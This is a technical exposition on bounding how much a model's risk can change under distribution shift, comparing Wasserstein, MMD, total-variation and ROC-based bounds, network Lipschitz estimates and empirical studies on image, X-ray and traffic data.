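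An upper limit on W1 doesn't need these terms, because the estimate already errs upwards on average. The only danger is a sample that happens to give an unusually low value, and Weed and Bach prove that the distance rarely strays far from its average. If all inputs lie within a distance D of each other, and both samples have size n, replacing one input changes the estimate by at most D/n. A standard concentration inequality (McDiarmid's) then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

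W1(P,Q) ≤ W1(Pₙ,Qₙ) + D · √(log(1/δ)/n).

For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the added term is 0.017 · D. The bound remains valid in high dimensions, but it is loose because W1(Pₙ,Qₙ) is inflated.

For the MMD, the inequality of Gretton and colleagues implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the biased estimate from two samples of size n is within

2√(K/n) · (2 + √log(4/δ))

of the true value. This is 0.082 for n = 10,000, K = 1 and δ = 0.05, about nine times the typical error in the table, because it has to hold for every distribution. The loss's norm multiplies this margin as well as the estimate, so a loss with norm 10 has a margin of 0.82 before any shift.

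High dimension can also weaken the MMD. Suppose we add 19 inputs to the running example, all N(0,1) before and after the shift. With a kernel of width 1 on all 20 inputs, the MMD falls from 0.217 to 0.0012, far below the typical sampling error of 0.014 for samples of 10,000. The median heuristic would choose a width of about 6 and raise the MMD to 0.061. But the loss, a bump of width 1, is too narrow to belong to that kernel's function space, so the larger MMD gives no bound on the risk.

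### Fewer dimensions, slices and blurring

Real inputs rarely fill the whole input space. Weed and Bach show that the rate depends on the intrinsic dimension, which for inputs on a smooth surface is the dimension of the surface. Images with thousands of pixels that vary in only five ways give a rate of n^(−1/5). The error can fall even faster at small sample sizes. If the inputs form ten clusters of radius 0.01, with no two inputs more than 1 apart, the average error is at most 12 · √(10/n) for n up to 25,000, because the spread within each cluster matters only for larger samples. An operator who relies on intrinsic dimension keeps the original risk bound, since the distance is still W1.

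Two other remedies change the distance and therefore the losses that the bound covers. The sliced Wasserstein distance is the one-dimensional W1 between the input distributions projected onto a line, averaged over all directions of the line. It is quick to compute and converges at n^(−1/2). But projection never lengthens a distance, so the sliced distance is at most W1 and often far below it. If one of 20 independent N(0,1) inputs shifts by 0.5, W1 is 0.5 and the sliced distance is 0.09. For a loss that depends on the shifted input as in the running example, L times the sliced distance is 0.055, less than half the true risk change of 0.114.

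The sliced distance gives a bound for losses that are averages, over all directions, of one-dimensional functions with slope at most L. When the expected loss depends on a single known combination of the inputs, such as a linear model's score, W1 along that direction is a better choice. In this example, it recovers the valid bound of 0.303.

The smoothed Wasserstein distance adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to both distributions before comparing them. Blurring fills the empty cubes, and the rate becomes n^(−1/2) in any dimension, although the constant in front can grow exponentially with d. The smoothed distance supports the usual bound if g is the Gaussian blur of a function with slope at most L. For any other loss with slope L, blurring changes each of the two risks by up to about Lσ√d, so

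|R(Q) − R(P)| ≤ L · (smoothed W1 + 2σ√d).

With 20 inputs and σ = 0.1, the correction is about 0.9 · L. Adding less noise reduces the correction but brings back the slow convergence that the noise was meant to prevent.

### Distances between learned features

Features from a neural network are shorter vectors than raw images or text, often with a lower intrinsic dimension, so distances between them are cheaper to compute and can need less data. Write φ(x) for the features of x. The bound carries over if the expected loss depends on the input only through its features, so that g(x) = u(φ(x)) for some function u with slope at most L_φ:

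|R(Q) − R(P)| ≤ L_φ · W1(φ(P), φ(Q)),

where φ(P) and φ(Q) are the distributions of the features. The slope must now be measured in feature space. If the features come from the deployed network's own last hidden layer, its outputs certainly depend on nothing else and the slope of the outputs is easy to find. The labels may still depend on something that the features omit.

When a feature extractor discards information that helps predict the label, covariate shift in the inputs can become concept shift in the features. Suppose a patient's record includes age, and the feature extractor discards it. At every feature value, 10% of young patients and 50% of old ones have a disease, both before and after the shift. Old patients make up 10% of the validation data and 50% of the deployment data at every feature value. The probability of disease given the features then rises from 14% to 30%. The error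 rate of a model that always predicts "healthy" rises by the same amount, even if the distance between the feature distributions is zero. On the full records, which include age, this is covariate shift, and W1 would be positive.

Anjidani and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the feature map is bi-Lipschitz, meaning that it neither stretches nor shrinks any distance by more than a fixed factor. If features are always at least *a* times as far apart as their inputs, W1 between the inputs is at most 1/*a* times W1 between the features. They treat this scale factor as a setting and report its value, which is 1 by default for normalised features, but nothing in the data justifies that default.

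The assumption is also demanding, because a bi-Lipschitz map must give different inputs different features. ResNet-50 turns about 150,000 pixel values into 2,048 features, so it can satisfy the assumption only if the images that occur lie on a surface of much lower dimension than the pixel space. A bi-Lipschitz map also preserves intrinsic dimension, by Weed and Bach's definitions, so the estimated distance converges as slowly on the features as on the inputs. Faster convergence requires a map that gives some different inputs the same features, and someone then has to argue that those inputs have the same expected loss.

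### The Lipschitz constant of a network

The loss constant L in the Wasserstein bound has one part that depends on the labels and cannot be determined by inspecting the network, and another part, L_x, that depends on the network and the loss function. For cross-entropy, L_x is at most √2 times the Lipschitz constant of the network's outputs. Computing that constant exactly is NP-hard (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025, *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*), so researchers look for certified upper bounds.

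The simplest upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant is the product of the Lipschitz constants of its layers. For a layer of weights followed by a standard activation function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the constant is at most the largest factor by which the weight matrix can stretch a vector. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu et al., 2026) reports that earlier experiments found the product too large by factors from 100 to more than 10²⁰. In a small example from the paper, one neuron computes y = ReLU(1000x) and the next computes ReLU(−1000y). The product is a million, but the true constant is 0 because y is never negative and the output is therefore always zero.

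The product of the layers' constants can be too large even when each constant is accurate, because multiplying them assumes that every layer stretches the same change as much as it can. As an example of an accurate constant, *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves a constant of 1/2 for softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, and measures values of up to 0.4999 on the attention scores of the language model GPT-2.

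LipSDP, a method from 2019, accounts for some of the interaction between layers. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) describes how LipSDP takes the limits on an activation function's slope, which lies between 0 and 1, and encodes them as quadratic constraints in a semidefinite program, a kind of optimisation over matrices. The matrix grows with the depth of the network, and the program soon requires too much computation to be practical. ECLipsE splits the program into a sequence of small ones, one per layer, so that the computation grows only in proportion to depth. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) cites experiments in which ECLipsE's bounds are nearly as tight as LipSDP's.

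On a three-layer network for handwritten digits, Kuang and colleagues obtained a bound of 26.78 from the product and 17.88 from ECLipsE, which took nearly five minutes. They also tried rescaling, which multiplies the weights into a ReLU neuron by some factor and divides the weights out of it by the same factor. This changes the product but not the network's outputs. Searching for the best factors lowered the product to 21.94 in 31 seconds, more than half of ECLipsE's improvement. With the bound of 17.88, cross-entropy could change by 25 for each unit of distance, so an average movement of 0.01 could add 0.25 to the risk, before counting the label part of L.

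Restricting the region of inputs tightens the constant. Xu and Sivaranjani certify bounds over a ball around a chosen input, and for very small balls these approach the exact slope at the centre. But a risk bound requires a constant that holds for every pair of inputs the transport plan might join. This usually means a large region, where local information helps much less.

Transformers, which modern language models use, are harder still, because standard self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) changed the architecture and limited the weights throughout training. Their 145-million-parameter model with a certified bound below 10 correctly predicted 21.2% of tokens (words or word fragments) in internet text, against 39.4% for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model,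 they had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴. The true constant is probably far smaller, because the largest activation in the network with the 10²⁶⁴ bound was 160 on a batch of 393,000 tokens, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. But a guarantee has to be based on the certified bound, and no measured W1 is small enough to offset a factor of 10²⁶⁴.

Constraints reduce accuracy less in small networks. The same researchers trained an image classifier with a bound of 15.2 that was as accurate as one with a bound of 7,618.8, at about 45%. An operator who wants a usable constant will therefore do better by having the developers train for one than by certifying a finished network.

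### Gradient quantiles

Anjidani and colleagues replace L_x with the 99th percentile of the loss's gradient, which takes little computation for a network of any size and reflects slopes where data occur. This percentile isn't an upper bound on the slope, because the largest slope may lie in the top 1% or between the examples.

Suppose validation inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the loss is zero up to x = 0.995 and then rises with slope 200 to 1 at x = 1. The gradient is zero for 99.5% of inputs, so its 99th percentile is also zero. Using that percentile as the loss constant gives a bound of zero on the change in risk. But if all deployment inputs are at 1, the risk rises from 0.0025 to 1.

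Anjidani and colleagues give a finite-sample guarantee for the quantile, but it covers only how well the sample quantile estimates the true one. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the estimated 99th percentile lies above the true 97.6th. More data would give a more precise estimate of the 99th percentile but would not bound the maximum.

### The norm in a kernel space

For the MMD bound, the loss constant is the RKHS norm of g, and finite data give only a lower limit on it. The smallest-norm function in the space that passes through the observed values has an explicit formula, and g's norm is at least as large as that function's. In the running example, where g's true norm is 1, observing g at x = 0 shows that the norm is at least 0.607. Adding x = 2 raises this lower limit to 0.805, and adding x = 1 raises it to 1. At every stage, the data are also consistent with a much rougher function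 that agrees with g at the observed points and oscillates between them.

*Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* extrapolates from how the lower limit grows as the points become denser. If g is somewhat smoother than the kernel requires, the gap between the lower limit and the true norm shrinks at a predictable rate, and fitting that rate gives estimates of both the norm and an upper limit on it. On one-dimensional test functions with known norms, the estimated upper limit was within 1% of the true norm but sometimes fell below it. For a sine wave, the estimate was 65.03 against a true norm of 64.69 with one kernel, and 4.49873 against 4.49880 with a rougher one. The paper describes the algorithms as partly heuristic.

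The method cannot be used with most deployed models, for three reasons. It excludes the Gaussian kernel, for which the necessary theory is missing. It needs a dense grid of points. The two-dimensional tests used up to 81 points per axis, and the same spacing in ten dimensions would take about 10¹⁹ points. It also needs exact values of g rather than individual losses with label noise. For example, if two inputs are 0.1 apart and only one is classified correctly, their losses would imply a norm of at least 10 for a Gaussian kernel of width 1, even if the expected loss hardly varies between them.

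*PACSBO* (2024), a method for tuning controllers safely, estimates the unknown function's norm with a neural network and checks the estimate against randomly generated functions from the RKHS. Its probabilistic guarantee assumes that those functions have, on average, a larger norm than the unknown function, which is close to assuming the bound it is meant to establish. Much of the field assumes a known bound on the norm. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026), for example, derives its guarantees for a function whose norm is at most a known number B, and calls this assumption common.

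## How tight the bounds are on real models

A bound on the risk change can be too large for four reasons. The model's loss usually differs from the worst function in the class, the operator may know only an overestimate of the loss constant, and sampling adds a margin for error. Fourth, a guarantee computed from training data must allow for the model having been fitted to those data.

The running example shows how the first three add up. The table gives the MMD bound with a Gaussian kernel of width 1 when the input distribution shifts from N(0,1) to N(0.5,1).

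| What the operator knows | Limit on the risk change |
|---|---|
| The true risk change | 0.114 |
| The exact MMD and the exact norm of the loss, which is 1 | 0.217 |
| Two samples of 10,000 inputs, at 95% confidence, and the exact norm | 0.30 |
| The same samples, and that the norm is at most 2 | 0.60 |

The operator must also estimate the risk at validation. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating it from 10,000 labelled examples not used in training adds only 0.012 to the bound.

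If the developers reuse the training examples instead, the margin is far larger. Training chooses weights that do well on those examples, so the guarantee has to hold for every network that training could have produced. An early domain adaptation bound by Ben-David and others does this with the VC dimension d, a measure of how many labellings a class of models can reproduce. For n examples, it adds

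√( 4 · (d · log(2en/d) + log(4/δ)) / n ).

This term alone exceeds 1 until there are about 18 examples per unit of d, and for neural networks d grows faster than the number of weights. An operator who checks a finished model on held-out data can leave the term out. Most published domain adaptation bounds include such a term because they are meant to explain learning. The term strongly affects the main test of how tight these bounds are.

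### A test on digits and chest X-rays

Breitholtz and Johansson surveyed 25 domain adaptation bounds and found none that anyone had computed in full for a neural network, though some papers had computed individual terms, usually for simpler models. They judged only nine of the bounds tractable for neural networks. Many of the others require a search over every network in a class.

They then computed four bounds themselves, using PAC-Bayes theory, which gives guarantees for the average risk of randomly drawn networks. The developers choose a distribution π over network weights, the prior, without using the data on which they will evaluate the bound. Training leads to another distribution, the posterior ρ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average risk under P of networks drawn from ρ is at most

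(average error on n examples)/γ + (KL(ρ‖π) + log(1/δ)) / (2γ(1 − γ)n),

for any fixed γ between 0 and 1. The KL divergence here measures how far training has moved the weights. Since γ(1 − γ) is at most 1/4, the second term is at least 2 · KL/n, and the bound is vacuous once the KL divergence reaches half the number of examples. A deep network's weights usually move that far from a random starting point within a few passes through the data.

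Data-dependent priors reduce the KL term. Breitholtz and Johansson trained a network for one pass on part of the data and centred the prior on the resulting weights. They continued training on all the data for five passes, centred the posterior on the final weights, and evaluated the bound on the examples the prior had not used. This placed the prior close to the posterior, which made the KL divergence much smaller.

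The four bounds account for the shift in different ways.

| Bound | Treatment of the shift | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| MMD | Adds the MMD between the inputs | A sufficiently smooth expected loss |
| Importance weighting | Multiplies each source loss by q(x)/p(x) | Overlap |
| Multiplicative | Multiplies source errors by the largest value of q(x)/p(x) | Overlap |
| Additive | Adds changes in how often random networks disagree and how often they are wrong together | Deployment labels |

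Overlap means that any input possible in deployment was also possible at validation. Breitholtz and Johansson built two tasks that satisfy both overlap and covariate shift. The first mixes MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with MNIST-M, which shows the same kind of digits on patches of photographs. The source data contain 11/12 of the plain zeros and 1/12 of the photographic ones. The photographic share rises by 1/12 with each digit, and the remaining images form the deployment data. The networks classify each image as a digit from 0–4 or from 5–9.

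In the second task, networks classify chest X-rays by whether they show an abnormality. The source data combine one hospital collection, CheXpert, with 20% of another, ChestX-ray14. The deployment data are the remaining 80% of ChestX-ray14. In both tasks, the largest density ratio q(x)/p(x) is about 11.

All four bounds were above 100% on both tasks without data-dependent priors. Using these priors lowered the bounds substantially and made some non-vacuous. The additive bound was the tightest, but Breitholtz and Johansson had to use deployment labels to compute it. The importance-weighting bound was nearly as tight, and it was the tightest that an operator could estimate without those labels.

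Importance weighting did well because it has no worst-case function. Under covariate shift and overlap,

E_P[ (q(x)/p(x)) · g(x) ] = E_Q[g],

so the reweighted source risk is the deployment risk, apart from sampling error. The largest density ratio, 11, multiplies the KL term, but a data-dependent prior keeps that term small. These were favourable conditions, since Breitholtz and Johansson knew the exact weights from how they had built the tasks. An operator would have to estimate them, and in high dimensions even two normal distributions with slightly different means can have almost no overlap.

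The MMD bound does not need overlap, and they consider it the most promising choice when overlap fails. In their experiments, however, the MMD was large and dominated the bound early in training. It depends only on the inputs, so it was the same for every network, and neither a better prior nor a switch to held-out data can reduce it. It is also the only main term of the bound that would remain for an operator monitoring a fixed model. They measured it on raw pixels, where a photographic background changes much of the image without changing the digit.

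The bounds were also poor for deciding when to stop training, because they were not lowest when deployment error was lowest. They tended to be lower for network architectures that performed better, but Breitholtz and Johansson call this evidence inconclusive.

### The missing norm

Their MMD bound adds the MMD to the source risk, whereas the version by Anjidani and colleagues first multiplies the MMD by the norm of the expected loss. Leaving out the norm is correct if the norm is at most 1.

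Breitholtz and Johansson state a weaker condition, that some function in the kernel's space bounds the expected loss at every input, but this does not guarantee the bound on risk. Suppose all validation inputs are at 0, all deployment inputs are at 0.1, and the kernel is Gaussian with width 1. Let the loss be zero to the left of 0.05 and elsewhere equal to the kernel function centred at 0.1. That function has norm 1 and is never below the loss, so the condition holds. The MMD is 0.10, but the risk rises from 0 to 1.

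A norm of at most 1 is a strict requirement, and an error rate that jumps at the decision boundary cannot meet it. Averaging over random networks smooths those jumps, but the smoothed loss may still have a norm above 1. Breitholtz and Johansson computed the MMD for several kernel widths and kept the largest value, so the norm needs to be at most 1 for at least one of those kernels. They did not adjust the value for sampling error. If the true norm were 5, the MMD term would be five times as large, so their results are favourable to the MMD bound.

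They acknowledge that the assumption cannot be tested unless the two distributions overlap, and compare it to assuming that some classifier has a small joint error on both.

### Newer certificates

The randomised image classifiers of Kumar and colleagues remain a rare case in which a Wasserstein guarantee came close to the measured accuracy of ordinary networks. More recent work has tightened the worst case for networks without randomisation. Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, replaces the steepest slope of the loss with a curve. For a distance t, let Δ(t) be the most that the loss can rise when any one of the validation examples moves by at most t. Let C be the lowest concave curve that is nowhere below Δ. If the deployment distribution is within a Wasserstein distance ε of the validation sample, its risk is at most

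validation risk + C(ε).

The proof follows a transport plan and applies Jensen's inequality to C, as the proof for randomised classifiers does. The curve can't be above the straight line Lε, because a loss with slope at most L rises by at most Lt over a distance t. In the running example with ε = 0.5, this method gives an upper bound of 0.848 on the risk, compared with a Lipschitz bound of 0.854 and an exact worst case of 0.816.

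The curve is more useful when the loss has jumps and L is infinite. Suppose a classifier gets most validation inputs right, and the smallest distance from any of these inputs to an error is r. No movement shorter than r can cause a new error, so Δ jumps from 0 to 1 at r. The lowest concave curve above Δ is min(ε/r, 1). This gives a finite bound, but r depends on the single correctly classified input closest to an error, and for image classifiers it can be tiny.

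Computing Δ exactly is impractical for a deep network, so Chu derives an upper bound, called the adversarial score, layer by layer. In a regression experiment on real data, this score gave tighter bounds than the Lipschitz bound. Chu also notes that estimates based on average gradients are accurate only as ε approaches zero and are not upper bounds. Chu's certificates, like those for randomised classifiers, start from an assumed distance ε.

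### Ranking shifts by distance

A loose bound could still help rank shifts. A fixed model has the same loss constant for every shift, so ranking shifts by their bounds gives the same order as ranking them by distance. If the bound were always ten times too large, the ranking would be perfect, and a few labelled examples would be enough to correct the scale.

The ratio of the true change to the bound varies, however. For the MMD, it is the cosine of the angle between the loss and the witness function, which depends on the direction of the shift. The table shows the effect in the running example for three kinds of shift away from N(0,1), measured by W1.

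| Kind of shift | Risk change at W1 = 0.25 | Risk change at W1 = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean moves right | +0.064 | +0.114 |
| Mean moves left | −0.072 | −0.148 |
| Spread grows, mean stays at 0 | −0.046 | −0.094 |

Within each row, doubling the distance roughly doubles the change in risk, so a line fitted to small shifts predicts the change under larger ones well. The same line fails in another row. For example, an operator who had seen only shifts to the right would expect an increase in spread with W1 = 0.5 to raise the risk by 0.114, but it lowers the risk by 0.094.

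Image classifiers behave in much the same way. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, studied ImageNet-C, which applies corruptions such as blur, noise and fog to photographs at five levels of severity. They used a ResNet-50 network, whose batch normalisation layers store the mean and standard deviation of each internal feature. They recomputed these statistics on the corrupted images. If a feature's mean and standard deviation are μ_P and σ_P on clean images and μ_Q and σ_Q on corrupted ones, its squared distance is

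( (μ_Q − μ_P)² + (σ_Q − σ_P)² ) / σ_P².

This is a squared Wasserstein distance between two normal distributions, rescaled by the clean images' variance. The distance is of order 2, meaning that it averages squared movements. It ignores correlations between features and changes in the shape of their distributions, so it is not the distance in the risk bound.

The distance, averaged over the network's layers, was roughly linear in the error rate, especially within each broad category of corruption. A line fitted to one corruption at different severities predicted accuracy to within about 1–2 percentage points on average. When Schneider and colleagues applied that line to other corruptions in the same category, its predictions were off by 5–15 points on average, usually with a systematic offset. A plausible reason is that more blur moves the features further in roughly the same direction, while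 another type of corruption moves them in a different direction.

A monitor that relied on the same statistics would have missed an 11.7-point drop in accuracy on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs collected to resemble the original test set. Schneider and colleagues saw no improvement from recomputing the statistics on ImageNet-V2, and inferred that the statistics had not shifted systematically. A later analysis attributed all but 3.6 points of the drop to a bias in how the collectors selected the images.

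### From synthetic shifts to natural ones

In *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021) tested whether a relation learned on one family of shifts holds for another. For a range of ImageNet classifiers, they fitted a line predicting accuracy loss from distance on one group of synthetic corruptions, then applied it to unseen shifts.

The distances predicted accuracy well on other synthetic corruptions. The Fréchet distance, which is the order-2 Wasserstein distance between normal distributions fitted to the features, worked best. Its predictions were off by 3.9 points on average, while assuming unchanged accuracy gave an error of 33 points.

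On natural shifts, such as sketches, artistic renditions and video frames, the distances lost their advantage. The MMD did best among them, estimating accuracy with an average error of 10 points. A simple baseline estimates accuracy as the network's average confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to its own prediction. Its error was slightly lower, at 9.2 points, and it needed no calibration on other shifts. Two distances based on classifiers trained to tell the datasets apart did not significantly improve on assuming no change in accuracy, which gave an error of 23 points.

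Guillory and colleagues suggest two explanations. The distances may mainly contain information about synthetic shifts, or a line fitted to synthetic shifts may have the wrong slope for natural ones. A further experiment on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen because they fool classifiers, gives the second explanation some support. Every method that used a fitted line did better when the line came from natural rather than synthetic shifts. But the distances still did worse than average confidence, which was itself off by about 48 points.

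Even a high correlation within one family can hide large individual errors. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023) found pairs of corrupted versions of the CIFAR-10 photographs that were almost the same distance from the training data, but on which a ResNet-50 network had very different accuracy (*On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error*).

| Distance | First dataset | Second dataset |
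|---|---|---|
| Fréchet | 223.36, accuracy 61.1% | 224.04, accuracy 47.0% |
| MMD | 87.63, accuracy 66.5% | 88.35, accuracy 47.7% |

Xie and colleagues conclude that distance is not a reliable substitute for accuracy, but in their results the Fréchet distance had an average rank correlation of 0.97 with the error rate across all the corrupted CIFAR-10 datasets. (A rank correlation of 1 means that the cases fall in the same order on both measures.) Both findings can hold because the corruption ranges from very mild to very severe. Distance separates mild corruption from severe, which is enough for a high correlation, but an estimate of the model's accuracy on a single dataset based on distance can still be wrong by 14 points or more.

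### Changes that the model ignores

Distances between raw inputs also count changes that have no effect on the model. In *Severe but Harmless*, Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026) tested two pretrained forecasting models, Chronos-2 and TimesFM, on traffic-sensor data. In each of three datasets, they compared weekdays with weekends, peak with off-peak hours, and one group of sensors with another. In seven of the nine comparisons, the forecasts were at least as accurate after the shift as before, with errors falling by up to 54.7%. In one dataset, the weekend shift had the lowest W1 of the three shifts but raised forecast errors by up to 29%. The difference in means and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance (the largest gap between two cumulative distributions) did not reliably identify the harmful shifts either.

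The design of the models explains why a large distance can be harmless. They subtract the mean of the recent readings and divide by the standard deviation before forecasting, then reverse both steps. If every past and future reading rises by b, the forecast also rises by b and its error stays the same, however large b is. W1 between the original and shifted readings is |b|. When Bishi and colleagues added 1,000 to real traffic series, Chronos-2's average error changed by only 0.78%, which they attribute to rounding. A Lipschitz bound would still be valid but loose, because its constant has to be large enough for changes in the shape of the series, which do affect the loss, and the bound applies that same constant to changes in level.

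The weekend result is weaker evidence against the bound itself, because Bishi and colleagues computed W1 between distributions of single readings, ignoring their order, while the models receive sequences of 512 readings. Weekend traffic may have similar readings in a different order, or the relationship between past and future traffic may differ, which would be concept shift. But single-variable distances are common in monitoring, and Leest and colleagues also describe such drift metrics as only weakly correlated with performance loss.

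A distance can also miss a harmful change because it leaves out the variable that changed. *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning* (2025) tests a reinforcement-learning agent that controls traffic. The agent's performance fell as the distance between traffic-phase distributions grew, with the number of vehicles held fixed. It also fell when the phase distribution was fixed and the number of vehicles rose above or dropped below the training level, which a distance between phase distributions does not measure. For tabular data, *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) reports benign shifts on income and hospital-readmission datasets, which total variation cannot distinguish from harmful ones.

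### Distances between losses

One remedy is to compare the distributions of the model's errors instead of its inputs. *Wasserstein-Regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) does this for conformal prediction, which predicts a range of values instead of a single number. The operator first computes a score, the size of the model's error |h(x) − y|, for each example in a labelled calibration set. For 90% coverage, the operator then finds the threshold τ that 90% of these scores do not exceed, and predicts all values within τ of the model's output. If the data do not shift, this range contains the true value about 90% of the time.

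After a shift, coverage can change. Let F_P and F_Q be the cumulative distributions of the scores before and after. The coverage gap is |F_P(τ) − F_Q(τ)|. If the density of the calibration scores never exceeds a number M, then

coverage gap ≤ √( 2M · W1(scores under P, scores under Q) ).

In one dimension, W1 is the area between the two cumulative curves. Suppose the curves are a vertical distance K apart at τ. Since F_P has slope at most M and neither curve ever falls, the gap on one side of τ must extend at least K/M before it closes. The area is therefore at least that of a triangle with height K and base K/M, so W1 ≥ K²/(2M), which rearranges to K ≤ √(2M·W1).

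This bound applies even though the loss jumps at τ, where a range switches between containing and missing the true value. The slope there is infinite, so the bound uses a limit on the density instead of a limit on the slope. However, it then depends on the square root of W1, which makes it loose for small shifts. If the calibration scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and every score rises by 0.01, coverage falls by 1 point, but the bound allows a drop of up to 14 points.

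Xu and colleagues tested how well several distances between score distributions track the coverage gap. They used six regression datasets on aircraft noise, traffic speed and the spread of epidemics, and formed test sets by mixing subsets of each dataset in random proportions. The table gives the Spearman rank correlation between each distance and the coverage gap, averaged over target coverages from 10% to 90%.

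| Dataset | W1 | Total variation | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil noise | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| PeMSD4 traffic | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| PeMSD8 traffic | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.51 |
| Seattle traffic | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| US epidemics | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Japan epidemics | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.53 |

W1 had the highest coefficient on every dataset except PeMSD4. The difference between mean scores, a much simpler measure, had coefficients from 0.37 to 0.85.

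Some of this correlation follows from how the two quantities are defined. W1 adds up the gap between the two cumulative curves over all scores, and the average coverage gap adds up the same gap over thresholds. They differ mainly in how much weight they give to each part of the range, so they should rise and fall together. A coefficient of 0.57 is low for two quantities so closely related. All the test sets for a dataset are mixtures of the same subsets, so the experiment does not test whether the relation holds for a new kind of shift.

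Computing the scores also requires deployment labels, as does computing the joint distance on inputs and labels. Xu and colleagues derive a second bound, which shows that W1 between the scores is at most the sum of an input term and a label term. The input term is W1 between the inputs times the Lipschitz constant of the score, and an operator can estimate W1 between the inputs without deployment labels. The label term is zero under covariate shift if the input fully determines the label. However, the coefficients in the table are for distances between scores, and a distance between inputs could again include changes that the model ignores.

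## Tighter bounds from using more of what is known

An IPM bound uses the distance between the input distributions and the class of functions that contains the loss. An operator usually also knows the model's source risk from validation data and can run the model on any input. Both the source risk and the model's outputs rule out worst cases that an IPM bound must cover.

### Starting from the source risk

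In the running example, where P is N(0,1) and Q is N(0.5,1), the total variation is 0.197. The loss whose average changes by that much is 0 to the left of 0.25 and 1 to the right, so its source risk is 40.1%. A model with a source risk of 2% cannot have this loss, but the total variation bound still adds the full 19.7 points, giving an upper bound of 21.7% on the deployment risk.

Kulynych and Asoodeh replace the single distance with a curve, the integral probability boundary. For each source risk r, it gives the largest deployment risk of any loss in the class F:

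β(r) = sup E_Q[f], over all f in F with E_P[f] ≤ r.

If the pointwise expected loss g belongs to F, the deployment risk is at most β(R(P)). The operator still has to assume covariate shift, so that g is the same before and after the shift.

Suppose F contains every function with values from 0 to 1. A loss of 1 at inputs near x adds to the source risk in proportion to p(x) and to the deployment risk in proportion to q(x). The worst loss is therefore 1 at the inputs with the highest ratios q(x)/p(x), with just enough of them included to bring the source risk to r. Statisticians use the same rule, called the likelihood-ratio test, to decide whether an input came from Q or from P. The source risk corresponds to the test's false-alarm rate and the deployment risk to its detection rate, so β is the test's ROC curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate. By the Neyman–Pearson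 lemma, no other test with the same false-alarm rate has a higher detection rate.

In the running example the ratio rises with x, so the worst loss is 1 above some threshold and 0 below it. Writing Φ for the cumulative distribution function of N(0,1),

β(r) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(r) + 0.5).

| Source risk | Limit from the boundary | Limit from total variation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 19.8% |
| 2% | 6.0% | 21.7% |
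| 10% | 21.7% | 29.7% |
| 40.1% | 59.9% | 59.9% |
| 90% | 96.3% | vacuous |

Total variation is the greatest height of the curve above the diagonal β(r) = r, so the two limits agree at a source risk of 0.401 and differ most for very low and very high risks. The running example's loss has a source risk of 0.551, close to the middle, so its limit falls only from 0.748 to 0.735. The true deployment risk is 0.664.

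The curve is steep near zero, so an operator needs a precise estimate of a low source risk. If a model makes 200 errors on 10,000 validation examples, an exact binomial calculation puts its source risk below about 2.2% with 95% confidence, and the limit on deployment risk becomes 6.6%. Hoeffding's inequality gives a looser margin of 1.2 percentage points, which raises the limit to 8.9%.

The same budgeting applies to Kulynych and Asoodeh's three-group population, whose shares change from 70%, 20% and 10% to 40%, 20% and 40%. Suppose again that the classifier is right half the time at validation. Its deployment accuracy is highest if it is always right on the group that grew, which contributes 10 points to validation accuracy and 40 to deployment accuracy, and on the unchanged group, which contributes 20 points to each. The remaining 20 points of validation accuracy come from the group that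 shrank, where each is worth 4/7 of a point in deployment. The total is about 71%. By symmetry the lowest possible accuracy is about 29%. Total variation gives a wider range, from 20% to 80%.

The difference between the two bounds is greater for an accurate classifier. If the validation error rate is 2%, the deployment error rate is at most 8%, which happens when all the errors are in the group whose share quadrupled. The total variation bound is 32%.

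Like total variation, the boundary is weak when inputs at deployment could not have occurred at validation. Loss on such inputs adds nothing to the source risk, so the worst-case loss can be 1 on all of them. If P and Q do not overlap, β(r) is 1 for every r, and the bound is vacuous.

### Why the Wasserstein bound does not improve

The boundary helps only if the source risk rules out some functions in the class. For the functions with slope at most 1, it rules out nothing of importance. Take the function whose average rises the most between P and Q. Adding a constant to it leaves its slope unchanged, so the shifted function is still in the class, and the constant can give it any source average. The largest rise is therefore W1 whatever the source risk, and

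β(r) = r + W1(P,Q).

Kulynych and Asoodeh prove this for every class of functions that is unchanged by adding constants or reversing signs. Their proof uses unbounded functions. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, an operator can compute both the Wasserstein bound and the bound from the ROC curve, and use the lower one.

The unit ball of an RKHS changes when one adds constants, so the MMD bound can improve. The source risk is the inner product ⟨g, μ_P⟩, which fixes the part of g that points along the mean embedding μ_P. Only the rest of g remains free. Let a be the average similarity between two source inputs, a′ the average between two deployment inputs, and b the average between one of each. For a loss with source risk r and norm at most B, the deployment risk is at most

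(b/a) · r + √(B² − r²/a) · √(a′ − b²/a).

In the running example with a kernel of width 1, where g has norm 1, this gives a bound of 0.676, compared with 0.768 for the ordinary MMD bound. The true deployment risk is 0.664, so knowing the source risk removes almost 90% of the gap between the ordinary bound and the true risk.

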